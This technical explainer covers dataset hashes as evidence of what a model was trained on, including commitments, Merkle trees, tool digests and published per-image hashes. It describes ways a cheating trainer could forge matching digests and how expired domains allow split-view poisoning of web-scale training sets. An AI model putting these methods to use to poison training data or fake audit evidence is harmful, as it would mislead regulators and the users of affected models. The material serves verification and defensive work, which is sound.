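# Dataset hashes as evidence of what a model was trained on

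## What a dataset hash is and which claims it is asked to support

A dataset hash is a short string of characters calculated from the bytes of a dataset. Identical copies of the dataset produce the same hash, while changing even one byte produces a different one. Model developers publish hashes alongside their datasets, store them in training logs and give them to auditors as evidence of what a model was trained on.

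Evidence of what a model was trained on is scarce, because nobody can read a list of training data off the model's weights. Some laws nevertheless require developers to disclose information about the data. California's AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI post high-level summaries of their training datasets, and the EU AI Act has a similar requirement for developers of general-purpose models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "enforcement gap" between these duties and the means of ensuring that disclosures are accurate. Hashes can close part of this gap, but how much depends on exactly what the developer claims.

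Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further for a special purpose) on 1,000,000 labelled patient records, and a regulator must assess the result before clinics may use it. The hospital group is the trainer, the party that makes a claim about training data, and the regulator is the verifier, the party that checks it. The group sends the regulator the model, a description of the records and a 64-character dataset hash.

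### One changed label

A dataset hash comes from a hash function, a public function that turns input of any length into a short output of fixed length. The output is called a digest or hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always returns 256 bits, which software usually prints as 64 hexadecimal characters.

Suppose that a small table lists three chest X-rays with a label beside each, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none, and that someone changes one label from 0 to 1. The codes that computers use for these two characters differ in a single bit, so the file changes by one bit, and the digest of the whole table changes throughout. The smallest possible table, a file that holds one label and no line break, is enough to see it:

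| Content of the file | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5feceb66ffc86f38d952786c6d696c79c2dbc239dd4e91b46729d73a27fb57e9 |
| 1 | 6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b |

These digests differ in 125 of their 256 bits, about as many as two random strings would. A pair of digests therefore can't be used to judge how much two datasets differ, since correcting one label changes about as many bits as replacing a million records. Adding a line break at the end of the file would also change the digest, even though the records would be the same.

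An attacker can also target a model by changing its training labels. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) covers this attack, called label-flipping, against systems that classify sounds. Its proposed defence combines hashes of every file in the pipeline, a Merkle tree (a tree of hashes over many records) for the dataset, and digital signatures.

### Honest trainers and cheating trainers

Datasets can have any length and digests cannot, so different datasets with the same digest must exist. The security of a hash function lies in the difficulty of finding them. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards agency, lists three properties that an approved function should have:

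- Second-preimage resistance: given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest, even with a free choice of both.
- Preimage resistance: given a randomly chosen digest, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.

If the hospital group is honest, it publishes the digest of its real records, and the threat is an intruder who wants to slip altered records into the regulator's copy. The intruder has to match a digest that is already fixed, and second-preimage resistance prevents that. A dishonest group is in a stronger position because it can prepare two datasets before it publishes anything, one clean and one with records it had no right to use. It could try to adjust both until their digests match, then train on one and show the regulator the other, but collision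 resistance prevents this.

Finding a collision is easier than finding a second preimage, though both are far from feasible with SHA-256. An attacker who can choose the inputs freely can compute many digests and look for any two that match. Since n digests form about n²/2 pairs, a 256-bit function gives a match after roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts, so NIST puts the collision strength of SHA-256 at 128 bits. Its second-preimage strength is 256 − L bits, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the input's length in 512-bit blocks. If each hospital record takes up one megabyte, the dataset has 8 × 10¹² bits, L is about 34, and the second-preimage strength is about 222 bits.

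The distinction matters in practice for older functions. Anyone with modest equipment can now make collisions for MD5, a 128-bit function from the early 1990s, even starting from two different files they choose, but nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on it. An MD5 hash is therefore still good for detecting a damaged download when the publisher is honest, but worthless when it comes from a trainer who may cheat. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) addresses the same concern in a design for trading data. One party publishes a hash of a dataset before any calculation on it starts, and the design relies on collision resistance to stop that party from substituting another dataset later.

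Software can also weaken a good hash function by shortening its output or applying it to only part of the data. MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, attaches a "dataset digest" to each table. According to VulDB's vulnerability report *mlflow 3.10.0 Digest Collision* (2026), this digest is an MD5 value cut to eight characters, and only the first 10,000 rows of a table's contents are hashed. Of the hospital's 1,000,000 records, 990,000 could change without affecting the digest, as long as the number of records stayed the same. Because the digest has only 32 bits, there is also a chance of about 25% that at least two of 50,000 datasets would share one by accident. GitLab's advisory on the flaw, *CVE-2026-10803* (2026), last updated in July 2026, lists versions up to 3.10.0 as affected and notes that the project had not responded. MLflow's source code recommends a length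 of eight characters, and the software also accepts any digest the user types in. This is adequate for telling one's own experiments apart, but a regulator should ask which function produced a digest, and over which bytes, before relying on it.

### Commitments and signatures

A commitment is a published value that fixes data the publisher may reveal later. The Weizmann Institute gives a stricter cryptographic definition, in which the data also stay hidden until then. Cryptographers call the first property binding (the publisher cannot switch to other data) and the second hiding (the published value leaks nothing about the data). *Commitment Schemes* (University of Tartu, 2010) explains that a collision-resistant hash is enough for a binding commitment. The publisher releases the digest first and the data later, and the other side hashes the data and checks that the result matches the digest.

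Hiding the input takes more than a plain digest, because anyone can recover the input when the possible values are few enough to try. If the hospital group "seals" a single label by publishing 6b86b273…, a reader of the table above knows that the label is 1. The usual remedy is to mix a long, secret random value into the input. Halevi and Micali's *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* gives an efficient scheme and proves it secure assuming only collision-free hashing.

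A digital signature links a message to a person or organisation. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a signature exposes unauthorised changes, authenticates the signer, and gives the recipient evidence to show a third party, so that the signer cannot easily deny having signed. Because a digest identifies all the data it was computed from, the hospital group can sign a million records by signing the digest's 64 characters. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, for instance that a certain model was trained on a dataset with a certain digest.

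### From file checksums to training data

Dataset hashes began as file checksums. Torchvision, a library for image models, still checks the datasets it downloads against stored MD5 values. According to a comment in Debian's copy of the source code, the library does not use MD5 for cryptography. Its programmers use the check only to catch broken downloads.

In 2021, Stokes, England and Kane at Microsoft built hashes into VAMP, a system meant to stop deliberate tampering. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* describes how they adapted it for machine learning from AMP, which authenticates images, video and audio. They say two earlier provenance systems against poisoned training data used no cryptographic hashes. In VAMP, every dataset, piece of software and model has a manifest signed by its creator, a machine-readable file with SHA-2 digests and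 other metadata. A model's manifest can point to the manifests of its training data, so a user can trace the model to its sources.

VAMP protects files from being altered between steps. The model's creator checks the dataset digests, trains the model, and then writes the model's manifest. The pointer from model to data is therefore the creator's own claim.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to remove the need for that trust. They defined a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any protocol by which a trainer can convince a verifier of the data that produced a given set of weights. The verifier's tests must, with high probability, accept a true report and reject one that names any other dataset, whatever feasible computation the trainer uses to deceive the verifier. They offered heuristic tests as a step towards this demanding definition,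 but no protocol that provably meets it.

### Six claims

Between a checksum and a Proof-of-Training-Data lie several claims that are easy to run together. In the hospital's case they are:

1. This copy of the records has the same bytes as the copy that someone hashed.
2. The records existed in this form by a certain date.
3. The hospital group says that the model came from these records.
4. The model did in fact train on them.
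5. It trained on nothing else.
6. The records are what their description says they are in origin, licence, consent and safety.

A bare digest supports only the claim about identical bytes. The regulator hashes the copy it has received and compares the result with the published digest. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a program that performs this check on model files and refuses to start a language model unless the file's length and SHA-256 digest both match the declared values. A successful check is labeled "integrity only". It ties the file to an expected value, but someone who could replace the file may also have been able to replace that value, so the regulator has to get the digest through a channel it trusts. The regulator also needs the records, or someone it trusts to hash them, and patient privacy may prevent this.

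A dataset hash can show that data existed by a given date only if someone other than the signer records that date, because signers can set their own clocks to any date, as Stokes and colleagues point out. If a timestamping service recorded the digest on 1 March, the records existed by then, since preimage resistance keeps anyone from publishing a made-up string and later finding data to match it. VAMP enters manifests in a ledger that preserves the order of publication. Committing to the data early also makes cheating harder. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examines schemes in which a trainer submits a record of a training run as proof of having done the work. A forger who must commit to the data beforehand has to invent all of it before submitting the record, and can't wait to see which steps the verifier picks.

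To show that a named party vouches for the model's origin, the regulator needs a signed statement containing digests of the records and the model, and a reason to believe that the signing key belongs to the hospital group. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what such a statement can cover besides the data: the version of the training code, the software environment, the settings and random seeds, the hardware and the logs. The signature binds all of this to the exact bytes of one model, so nobody can pass the statement off as describing another. If the statement proves false, the regulator knows whom to hold responsible.

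The hospital group's signed claim that it trained the model on these records may well be false, because signing it requires no training. *Attestream* (2026), a system for supplying data streams to machine-learning teams, requires the recipient to register the digest of a model derived from the data. A recipient who has trained nothing can register a junk digest for a small blockchain fee, so *Attestream* treats the rule as an incentive to report honestly and does not claim that it proves training. To show that the model did train on the records, the hospital group needs evidence about the computation. It can give the regulator a training transcript (the data in order, code, settings, random seeds and saved checkpoints) to re-run in part, or it can use zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware, which can provide evidence of a computation on data that the regulator never sees. The evidence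 has to cover the records in bulk, because a group could otherwise train on one clinic's patients and declare a million from all its hospitals, overstating the range of patients its model learned from.

A completeness claim, the claim that a trainer used no undeclared data, is harder to support. Shen and colleagues use "precision" for whether the trainer used the data it disclosed and "recall" for whether it disclosed all the data it used. A verifier can test a record against the model only if it knows the record exists. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, checks the two separately because a developer could train on privately scraped data first and on the trust's data afterwards. The checks of Choi and colleagues can miss a modest amount of extra data concentrated in a few parts of a run, and that may be enough to plant a backdoor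 or violate copyright. To support a completeness claim, a trainer has to account for every step of the run, from the starting weights to the final ones. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, attempt this with a signed chain of records covering every update to the weights, assuming that the trainer cannot find hash collisions. The hospital group began with a model that someone else had trained, so the most it can claim from its own run is that no other data went in after that point.

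Evidence about bytes or computation cannot establish that the records match their description. Fisa notes that source and licence are declarations in a *Caleta* manifest, and the software does not infer them from the contents of the file. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls the verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data, and cites a survey that found ambiguous or missing licence information across widely used datasets. Shen and colleagues observe that a regulator cannot find any trace of consent by querying the model. They expect that the push to check such statements may have to come from data workers, vendors or consumers who know that a disclosure is wrong. A digest also cannot show that a dataset is safe, because a poisoned dataset has just as valid a digest as a clean one. To check these claims, the regulator needs consent forms, contracts, and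 people who inspect the records. If an inspector draws 1,000 records and finds forged consent in forty of them, the digest prevents the hospital group from claiming that the inspector was looking at some other dataset.

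## Computing a dataset hash that someone else can reproduce

The hospital group's 64-character digest is useful only if the regulator can reproduce it from its own copy of the records. The two digests often differ for harmless reasons. Two people with the same million records will get different SHA-256 digests if one of them saved the table on Windows, sorted it by date or compressed it with newer software. To reproduce the digest, the regulator has to know which bytes the group hashed, how it combined the records into one value, and which hash function it used.

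### Archive, file or loaded table

The easiest thing to hash is the archive that people download. This takes one command, and a matching hash shows that the download is complete and unaltered. But archives also store metadata. A gzip file can contain the time of compression, and a tar file contains each file's modification time, so repacking an unchanged folder can produce a different hash. A regulator who has unpacked the archive and deleted it may be unable to rebuild it byte for byte.

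Hashing each file separately avoids this, and a failed check then shows which file is damaged. The digest still depends on how software wrote the file. Murdoch (2021), in *md5sum issues*, discusses a typical case from a mailing list for users of the statistics language R. One user's MD5 digests changed for every text file, including CSV tables, but not for PDF or Excel files. The likely cause was Git, a version-control program that can convert Unix line endings (one byte, LF) to Windows line endings (two bytes, CRLF) when it copies files to a Windows machine. Murdoch advised leaving files alone.

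Up to version 2, DVC, a tool for keeping versions of datasets alongside code, worked around the problem by converting CRLF to LF before hashing files that appeared to be text. It stored the original bytes, so two different files could share a digest, which was a problem when DVC misclassified a binary file as text. Version 3.0 dropped the conversion and hashes every file unchanged. A Windows text file can therefore have different digests under DVC 2 and DVC 3, and DVC's *cache migrate* command re-hashes old files under the new rule. Anyone who publishes a digest should also name the version of the software that computed it.

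Parquet, a compressed format for large tables, makes file digests even less stable. According to Mikhtoniuk (2021), in *arrow-digest*, the same data can produce different bytes depending on the program that writes the file and its version. Mikhtoniuk's package instead hashes the table's columns and values in memory. Its code, in Docs.rs' *array digest.rs*, hashes the data type before the values and explicitly handles missing entries.

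### Canonical forms

A canonical form is an agreed way to write data as bytes, so that equal data always give equal digests. For a table like the hospital group's, it needs a rule for each of these differences:

| Harmless difference | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | The same table saved by two programs | Hash the uncompressed values |
| Column order | "id, label" or "label, id" | Sort columns by name |
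| Line endings | LF or CRLF | Always use LF |
| Number format | 0.5, 0.50 or 5e-1 | Write each number as a 64-bit value in a fixed byte order |
| Missing values | Blank, "NA" or "NaN" | Use one reserved marker |
| Row order | By date or by patient | Sort by a unique record ID |

Some of these rules already exist as standards. For JSON, a common text format for structured data, RFC 8785 requires sorted keys, numbers in their shortest form and no optional spaces. A genomics package on Docs.rs applies this standard so that equal JSON data give equal bytes to hash. No rule can restore digits lost to rounding. The number 0.1 stored in 32 bits differs slightly from 0.1 stored in 64 bits, and converting the 32-bit value to 64 bits does not make them equal.

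A canonical form must also represent different datasets differently. StaticFrame's *Memoizing DataFrame Functions* points out that JSON cannot express every number type in the Python library NumPy. Two different tables can therefore become the same JSON text, and any hash function will then give them the same digest.

Joining fields without a boundary causes the same problem. In the design from *Poisoned Acoustics*, each record's hash covers the sample's ID, label and the hashes of its audio and feature files, joined directly. If IDs and labels can vary in length, sample 12 with label 3 and sample 1 with label 23 both begin "123". Writing each field's length in front of it removes the ambiguity.

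The hospital group could write each record as the patient's ID, the label and the SHA-256 digest of the X-ray file, with each field preceded by its length, and then sort the records by ID. Hashing the image file is safer than hashing the pixels, because the JPEG standard allows decoders to round differently, so two programs can load slightly different pixels from the same file.

A hash of sorted data doesn't capture the order in which the model saw the data. That order can affect the final weights, so a training transcript has to record it separately. The rules for preparing data before hashing also have to suit the type of data. For example, spaces at the end of a line may mean nothing in a table of patients, but they matter in a collection of Python code.

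It makes sense for the group to publish both kinds of digest, because a regulator who receives the original files can check the file digests with a standard command, and one who receives a converted copy can use the canonical digest. Neither digest helps identify near copies. That requires similarity hashes, which give similar outputs for similar inputs.

### Combining a million records into one digest

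A flat hash treats the whole dataset as one long string of bytes. It is simple, but correcting one label means rehashing the data, at least from the changed record onwards. To prove that one record belongs to the dataset, the hospital group has to hand over the whole dataset.

Hashing each record separately, then hashing the sorted list of those hashes, produces a dataset hash that doesn't depend on row order. With SHA-256, the list for 1,000,000 records takes 32 megabytes. Correcting a label requires rehashing only that record and the list. To check that a record is included, a regulator needs the list but not the other records.

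A Merkle tree shortens this proof by combining the hashes in pairs. With four records r1 to r4, and H for SHA-256 applied to the items in brackets, the calculation is:

```
h1 = H(0, r1)    h2 = H(0, r2)    h3 = H(0, r3)    h4 = H(0, r4)

h12 = H(1, h1, h2)                h34 = H(1, h3, h4)

root = H(1, h12, h34)
```

The last value is the Merkle root, the single digest that fixes all four records. Changing the label in r3 changes h3, h34 and the root, but not the other four hashes.

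Suppose the group has published the root and wants to show the regulator that r3 is in the dataset. It sends r3, its position (third), and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h4 and h12. The regulator computes h3 from the record, h34 from h3 and h4, and the root from h12 and h34, then compares the result with the published root. To pass off a record that was never in the tree, the group would have to find a collision in SHA-256. The regulator does not receive the other three records, although it could guess a very short one from its hash unless the group had added a secret random value (a salt) before hashing.

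The 0 and 1 at the front of each input distinguish records from pairs of hashes. Without them, a dataset of two records, one containing the bytes of h1 and h2 and the other those of h3 and h4, would have the same root as the original four. A program also needs a rule for pairing an odd number of hashes. Some programs repeat the last hash, which gives the datasets r1, r2, r3 and r1, r2, r3, r3 the same root. Publishing the number of records with the root shows which dataset the publisher means.

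An inclusion proof grows slowly with the size of the dataset because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes. A tree over 1,000,000 records has 20 levels above the records, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. One proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The inspector who draws 1,000 records to look for forged consent needs at most 640 kilobytes of proofs in addition to the records. For the roughly 9,600 recordings in *Poisoned Acoustics*, a proof has 14 hashes. In that paper's design, the trainer also recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if it does not match.

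Correcting one record among a million takes 21 hash calculations, one for the record and one for each level of the tree above it. Adding a record at the end takes about as many. Inserting one in the middle of a sorted list takes many more, because every later record moves along one place and the program has to rebuild much of the tree.

A multiset hash gives the same result in any order without sorting. ("Multiset" means a collection in which items can repeat.) Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, use one called a lattice hash, which turns each record into a list of numbers and adds the lists position by position:

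LtHash(M₁, …, Mₖ) = h(M₁) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

Here h is an ordinary hash function, and "mod q" means each total keeps only its remainder after division by q. In a toy version with two positions and q = 16, three records might hash to (3, 9), (15, 4) and (7, 8). Their sum is (25, 21), which reduces to (9, 5). Deleting the second record means subtracting (15, 4) from (9, 5), which gives (−6, 1), or (10, 1) after reduction. Adding the hashes of the first and third records also gives (10, 1) after reduction, so the digest can be updated without rereading those records. Two hospitals with separate records can also add their digests to get the digest of the combined dataset.

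Adding record hashes together gives an attacker more freedom than an ordinary hash does. Gan and Ghodsi use a 64-byte result made of 32 numbers of 16 bits each. Finding a collision in a good ordinary hash of that length would take about 2²⁵⁶ steps. With a sum, however, a cheating trainer could prepare many versions of each X-ray with invisible noise and search for a combination that gives the published total. If the trainer can vary a few hundred thousand records, the generalized birthday attack needs roughly 2⁴⁵ steps, which is within reach of ordinary computing clusters. A lattice hash needs a much longer output to resist a cheating trainer, and the version in Facebook's Folly library, which Gan and Ghodsi adapted, can produce 2,048 bytes. If the hash includes no record number, a trainer could also add 65,536 copies of one record without changing the digest, because the copies sum to zero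 in 16-bit arithmetic.

A lattice hash also lacks the short inclusion proofs that a Merkle tree provides. A group that expects spot checks is better off with a Merkle tree, but one that constantly shuffles or updates its data may prefer a lattice hash.

### Choosing a hash function

SHA-256 is the obvious default for evidence that a regulator will check. NIST approves both the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, and the newer SHA-3 family, and nobody has published a practical collision attack on the full version of either. NIST does not approve MD5. Researchers published the first SHA-1 collision in 2017, and NIST is phasing SHA-1 out of approved systems, aiming to finish by the end of 2030. BLAKE3, released in 2020, is much faster than SHA-256 on many processors because it hashes data as a tree of 1,024-byte chunks. It has no known practical weakness but is not a NIST standard, so a public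 authority may be unable to accept it.

US federal standards that restrict MD5 affect ordinary software. On computers that follow them, Python's MD5 function fails unless the programmer marks the call as not for security, according to a comment in Hugging Face's *insecure_hashlib.py*. The MySQL database used MD5 for its query digests up to version 5.7 and switched to SHA-256 in version 8.0, according to notes in its *sql_digest.h*.

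A collision method is dangerous only when someone can prepare the data before it is hashed, but that person need not be the trainer. For example, an outside clinic could supply X-rays to an honest hospital group that hashes files with MD5. The clinic could prepare a harmless image file and a poisoned one with the same digest, submit the harmless file for inspection, and later swap in the poisoned one. The group's records would show no change, even if it had built a SHA-256 Merkle tree from the MD5 digests, because both files have the same digest.

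An archive that already uses MD5 can add a stronger hash function with little extra processing time, since reading the files often takes longer than hashing them. Software from DANDI, a neuroscience data archive, can compute MD5, SHA-1, SHA-256 and SHA-512 in a single pass over a file.

Truncating a digest (keeping only part of it) weakens any of these functions. With n random digests of b bits, the chance that at least two are equal is about 1 − exp(−n²/2ᵇ⁺¹). For eight hexadecimal characters, or 32 bits, the chance passes one half at about 77,000 digests. A company that logs a few hundred training runs a day could reach that number within a year.

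Deliberate cheating takes even less time. The hospital group could take a clean dataset and a forbidden one and find 16 pairs of neighbouring rows in each that it can swap without consequence. Each dataset then has 2¹⁶ (65,536) versions, so there are 2³² ways to combine a clean version with a forbidden one. With a 32-bit digest over all the rows, the group can expect about one of these combinations to have matching digests.

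A truncated digest can be adequate if it is long enough. GA4GH, an alliance that sets standards for genomic data, truncates SHA-512 to 192 bits for its identifiers. *Truncated Digest Timing and Collision Analysis* finds this ample for GA4GH's purposes. An accidental match is extremely unlikely, and a deliberate collision would take about 2⁹⁶ attempts. That is below the minimum of 2¹¹² that NIST sets for digital signatures, so a trainer who wants to sign a digest should keep all 256 bits of SHA-256.

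### What common tools hash

Many machine-learning tools automatically attach a digest or "fingerprint" to a dataset. The table shows what each digest is computed from. TensorFlow Datasets is a library that downloads and prepares public datasets, and Croissant is a standard format for describing them.

| Tool | Input to the hash | Function and length |
|---|---|---|
| DVC 3, single file | All bytes | MD5, full |
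| DVC 3, folder | The list of files and their hashes | MD5, full |
| Hugging Face Hub, large file | All bytes | SHA-256, full |
| Hugging Face datasets library | Starting state and history of operations | 64-bit fingerprint |
| MLflow, pandas table | First 10,000 rows and the table's size | MD5, cut to 8 characters |
| MLflow, Spark table | The query that produces the table | MD5, cut to 8 characters |
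| MLflow, metadata-only dataset | Name, source and column types | Cut to 8 characters |
| MLflow, evaluation dataset | Number of rows, first 5 and last 5 rows, column names | MD5, full |
| TensorFlow Datasets | All bytes of each downloaded source file | SHA-256, full |
| Croissant | All bytes of a file, as declared by the publisher | Usually SHA-256, full |

The entries that cover all bytes of a file are the easiest for an outsider to reproduce, but there are exceptions. For data in cloud storage, an older version of DVC's documentation lists the ETag, an identifier assigned by the storage provider, as the hash value. On Amazon's S3, the ETag of a large file depends on how the uploader split it into parts, so two identical files can have different ETags. TensorFlow Datasets' checksum covers the files it downloads but not the examples it prepares from them. The Hub also gives each version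 of a repository a Git commit identifier, but this covers the author, date and earlier history as well as the files, so committing the same files again gives a new identifier.

The Hugging Face datasets library uses its fingerprint for a different purpose, which is to avoid repeating work, as Hugging Face's *The cache* explains. After each operation on a dataset, such as removing unlabelled X-rays, the library computes a new fingerprint from the old one and the operation's code and settings. If the user runs the same steps again, the library finds the matching fingerprint and loads the stored result. Two programmers who remove the same X-rays with differently written code will get the same rows but different fingerprints.

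The fingerprint can also depend on the computer or the software version. An older version of the code, in Hugging Face's *Source code for datasets.fingerprint*, includes each data file's last modification time. When the library cannot convert an operation into bytes, it warns the user and uses a random fingerprint. According to a bug report from August 2026 in Hugging Face's *github issues*, version 2.15.0 hashed dictionaries without sorting their entries, so the same settings in a different order could produce a different hash. These problems matter little for a cache, where the worst usual outcome is some repeated computation, but they mean that an auditor cannot treat a changed fingerprint as evidence of changed data. Per-stage digests, which hash the output of each step, would be a better record.

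Other caching software has similar limits. The fingerprints that Apache Hamilton computes (*Source code for hamilton.caching.fingerprinting*) are stable within one installation but can differ on another machine that uses a different hashing library.

MLflow's digests vary the most. For tables in Spark, a system for processing large datasets on many machines, MLflow hashes the "logical plan", roughly the query that produces the table. According to a comment in the code, this is faster and more consistent than hashing the records. If the hospital group corrects 10,000 labels in the underlying table and runs the same query again, the digest can stay the same. The digest of a metadata-only dataset involves no data at all. One example in MLflow's documentation is a collection of film reviews on a Stanford server. If someone replaced the file at that address, the digest would not reveal the change.

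The evaluation hash covers so few rows that it can miss nearly any change to a test set. If the hospital group tests its model on 10,000 X-rays, MLflow hashes only the first five and last five, along with their labels and the total number of rows. The group could replace the other 9,990 X-rays without changing the hash. A comment in the same file still says the hash covers the first and last 20 rows. The code also replaces any value it cannot hash with an empty string, so replacing one such value with another doesn't change the hash either.

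MLflow describes its digest as a "unique hash or fingerprint", but Databricks, the company that created MLflow, says in its documentation for programmers that the digest identifies a dataset only among datasets of the same name. MLflow also allows the logged data to differ from the source listed next to the digest, after filtering or other changes. An auditor could therefore download the listed source, compute its digest correctly and still not match the logged one.

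### Hashing on graphics processors

People who hash only a sample of a dataset usually do it to save time, but that is a weak reason if they only need to check the data once. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte language model in their tests, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, the hospital group's terabyte of X-rays would take about 50 minutes. The time becomes a burden when a trainer checks the data every time they are loaded, in case an insider or intruder has altered the stored copy.

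Sentry hashes the dataset on the same graphics processor (GPU) that trains the model. Conventional hash functions such as SHA-256 process a file in sequence, and each step needs the result of the previous one. This makes poor use of a GPU, which is built to run thousands of calculations at once. Sentry instead splits the data into blocks, hashes them in parallel and combines the results with a Merkle tree or a lattice hash.

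Sentry uses the lattice hash for datasets because training programs shuffle their data and often mix several sources. Each data provider first signs a digest of its own records. During training, Sentry hashes every record as it arrives on the GPU and adds the result to a running total for that provider, so shuffling doesn't change the final total. After one full pass, Sentry compares each total with that provider's signed digest.

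Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 and compared it with a conventional signing tool running on a 64-core AMD processor. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, and about 40,000 text samples from HellaSwag. Sentry loaded, checked and prepared the images up to 27 times faster and the text up to 10 times faster. With batches of 32 samples, checking took 41% of the preparation time for images on the conventional system and 13% with Sentry. For text, the share fell from 76% to 5%. Raising the number of data providers from 1 to 128 added only 15% to the checking time.

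The GPU speedup for model weights depended heavily on the hash function. With Merkle trees, the largest speedup was 269 times, for SHA-3 on GPT2-XL. With SHA-256 it was only 1.1 to 30 times, because modern AMD and Intel processors have built-in instructions for that function. The lattice hash gained the most, at up to 500 times faster on the GPU than on the CPU, also on GPT2-XL. Four different NVIDIA GPUs produced identical digests in the tests. A regulator without a GPU can compute the same digests, but it needs to know the block size and how Sentry combines the blocks. A standard SHA-256 command on the same file would give a different result.

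The datasets in these tests are small. The CIFAR-10 training images occupy about 150 megabytes, so the figures are a poor guide to a corpus of many terabytes, where reading from storage may take most of the time. Gan and Ghodsi describe Sentry's digest of an image as covering its raw pixels, and the block they hash for CIFAR-10 is exactly the size of the pixels, leaving no room for the label. Someone could therefore change a label from "pneumonia" to "none" without changing the digest. Including the label in each record's hash, as *Poisoned Acoustics* does, would fix this.

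Sentry can compare the totals only after the last batch of a pass, when the model has already trained on any altered records. If they don't match, the trainer would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and discard the work done since. A complete check before training starts would avoid this but take extra time.

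## Checking collected data against published hashes

The hospital group can hash its X-rays because it stores them. The model it started from may have learned from pictures on the web, which often have no official copy to hash. Publishers of large image datasets commonly release a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures from the original websites. LAION-5B, from the non-profit LAION, lists more than five billion pairs of addresses and captions. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy concerns also discourage publishers from distributing copies.

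In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) released CommonPool as a list of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) report in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. A hash of such a list covers only the text in it. One release of LAION-5B included hashes of each address and caption, which would stay the same even if every image at those addresses changed.

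### Changes between indexing and download

Many links soon stop working. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports that about 1.12 billion (81%) of the 1.39 billion links in DataComp-1B, *DataComp*'s best filtered subset, were valid. A DataComp crawl in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) fetched 76.1% of the links it tried. For *Theia* (2026), researchers wanted exactly 100,000 photographs from a much longer list of accident and disaster photographs, so their program replaced each dead link with another from the list. Two teams doing this in different months would get different photographs but cite the same dataset.

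A link that returns a different picture from the one the maintainer saw is harder to notice than a dead link. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem and calls it split-view poisoning. When an owner stops paying for a domain name and it expires, anyone can buy it and serve new pictures from the old addresses, while the captions in the list stay the same.

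An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for $60 a year by buying the domains with the most pictures per dollar. Older lists are more exposed. Expired domains hosted 0.29% of the pictures in LAION-2B-en, from 2022, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, from 2010. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed by then.

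To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, though they only returned "not found" errors. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each target label, such as "apple", they took 1,000 pictures with that word in the caption and replaced them with one unrelated picture. For 60% of the targets, the trained model then gave the unrelated picture the target label.

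### One hash for each picture

They propose publishing a SHA-256 digest of each picture next to its URL. The downloading program hashes each file it receives and discards any that don't match. To get past this check, the new owner of a domain would need a second preimage, meaning a different file with the same digest, which is computationally infeasible to find. The proposal assumes that the maintainer is honest and gives everyone the same list. Public logs could help people check that their lists match.

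Publishing hashes achieves little if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each and found only one that verified them. They added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. They also wrote to the dataset maintainers, and report that six datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. CommonPool had a SHA-256 hash for each picture from the start.

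LAION (2024) gives a slightly different account, saying that it computed MD5 and SHA-1 hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023, in response to the study. The sample command in the *img2dataset* documentation on PyPI also uses MD5 for datasets like LAION-5B. Checking MD5 hashes should still stop someone who bought a domain after March 2023, but not a website owner who had prepared two images with the same MD5 hash beforehand.

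A per-picture hash also detects only changes made after it was computed. LAION-5B draws on web crawls up to September 2022, several months before LAION hashed the pictures. Carlini and colleagues say that the original bytes for LAION-400M, released in 2021, were not saved, so any hashes must come from a later download. If an attacker swapped a picture before it was hashed, the swapped picture would pass the check.

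img2dataset does not check hashes by default, and the check has to happen during the download. By default, the program then resizes each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and saves it as a new JPEG file. The new file's hash no longer matches the published one. CommonPool's download script also blurs faces by default. A regulator who receives only the processed pictures therefore cannot repeat the check.

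### What strict checking costs

Carlini and colleagues compared the original Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M) files, downloaded in 2018, with a new download from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Rejecting every image whose hash had changed would leave about 38% of what people could still download, and a third of the original dataset. They say that LAION-400M's maintainers made hash checking optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

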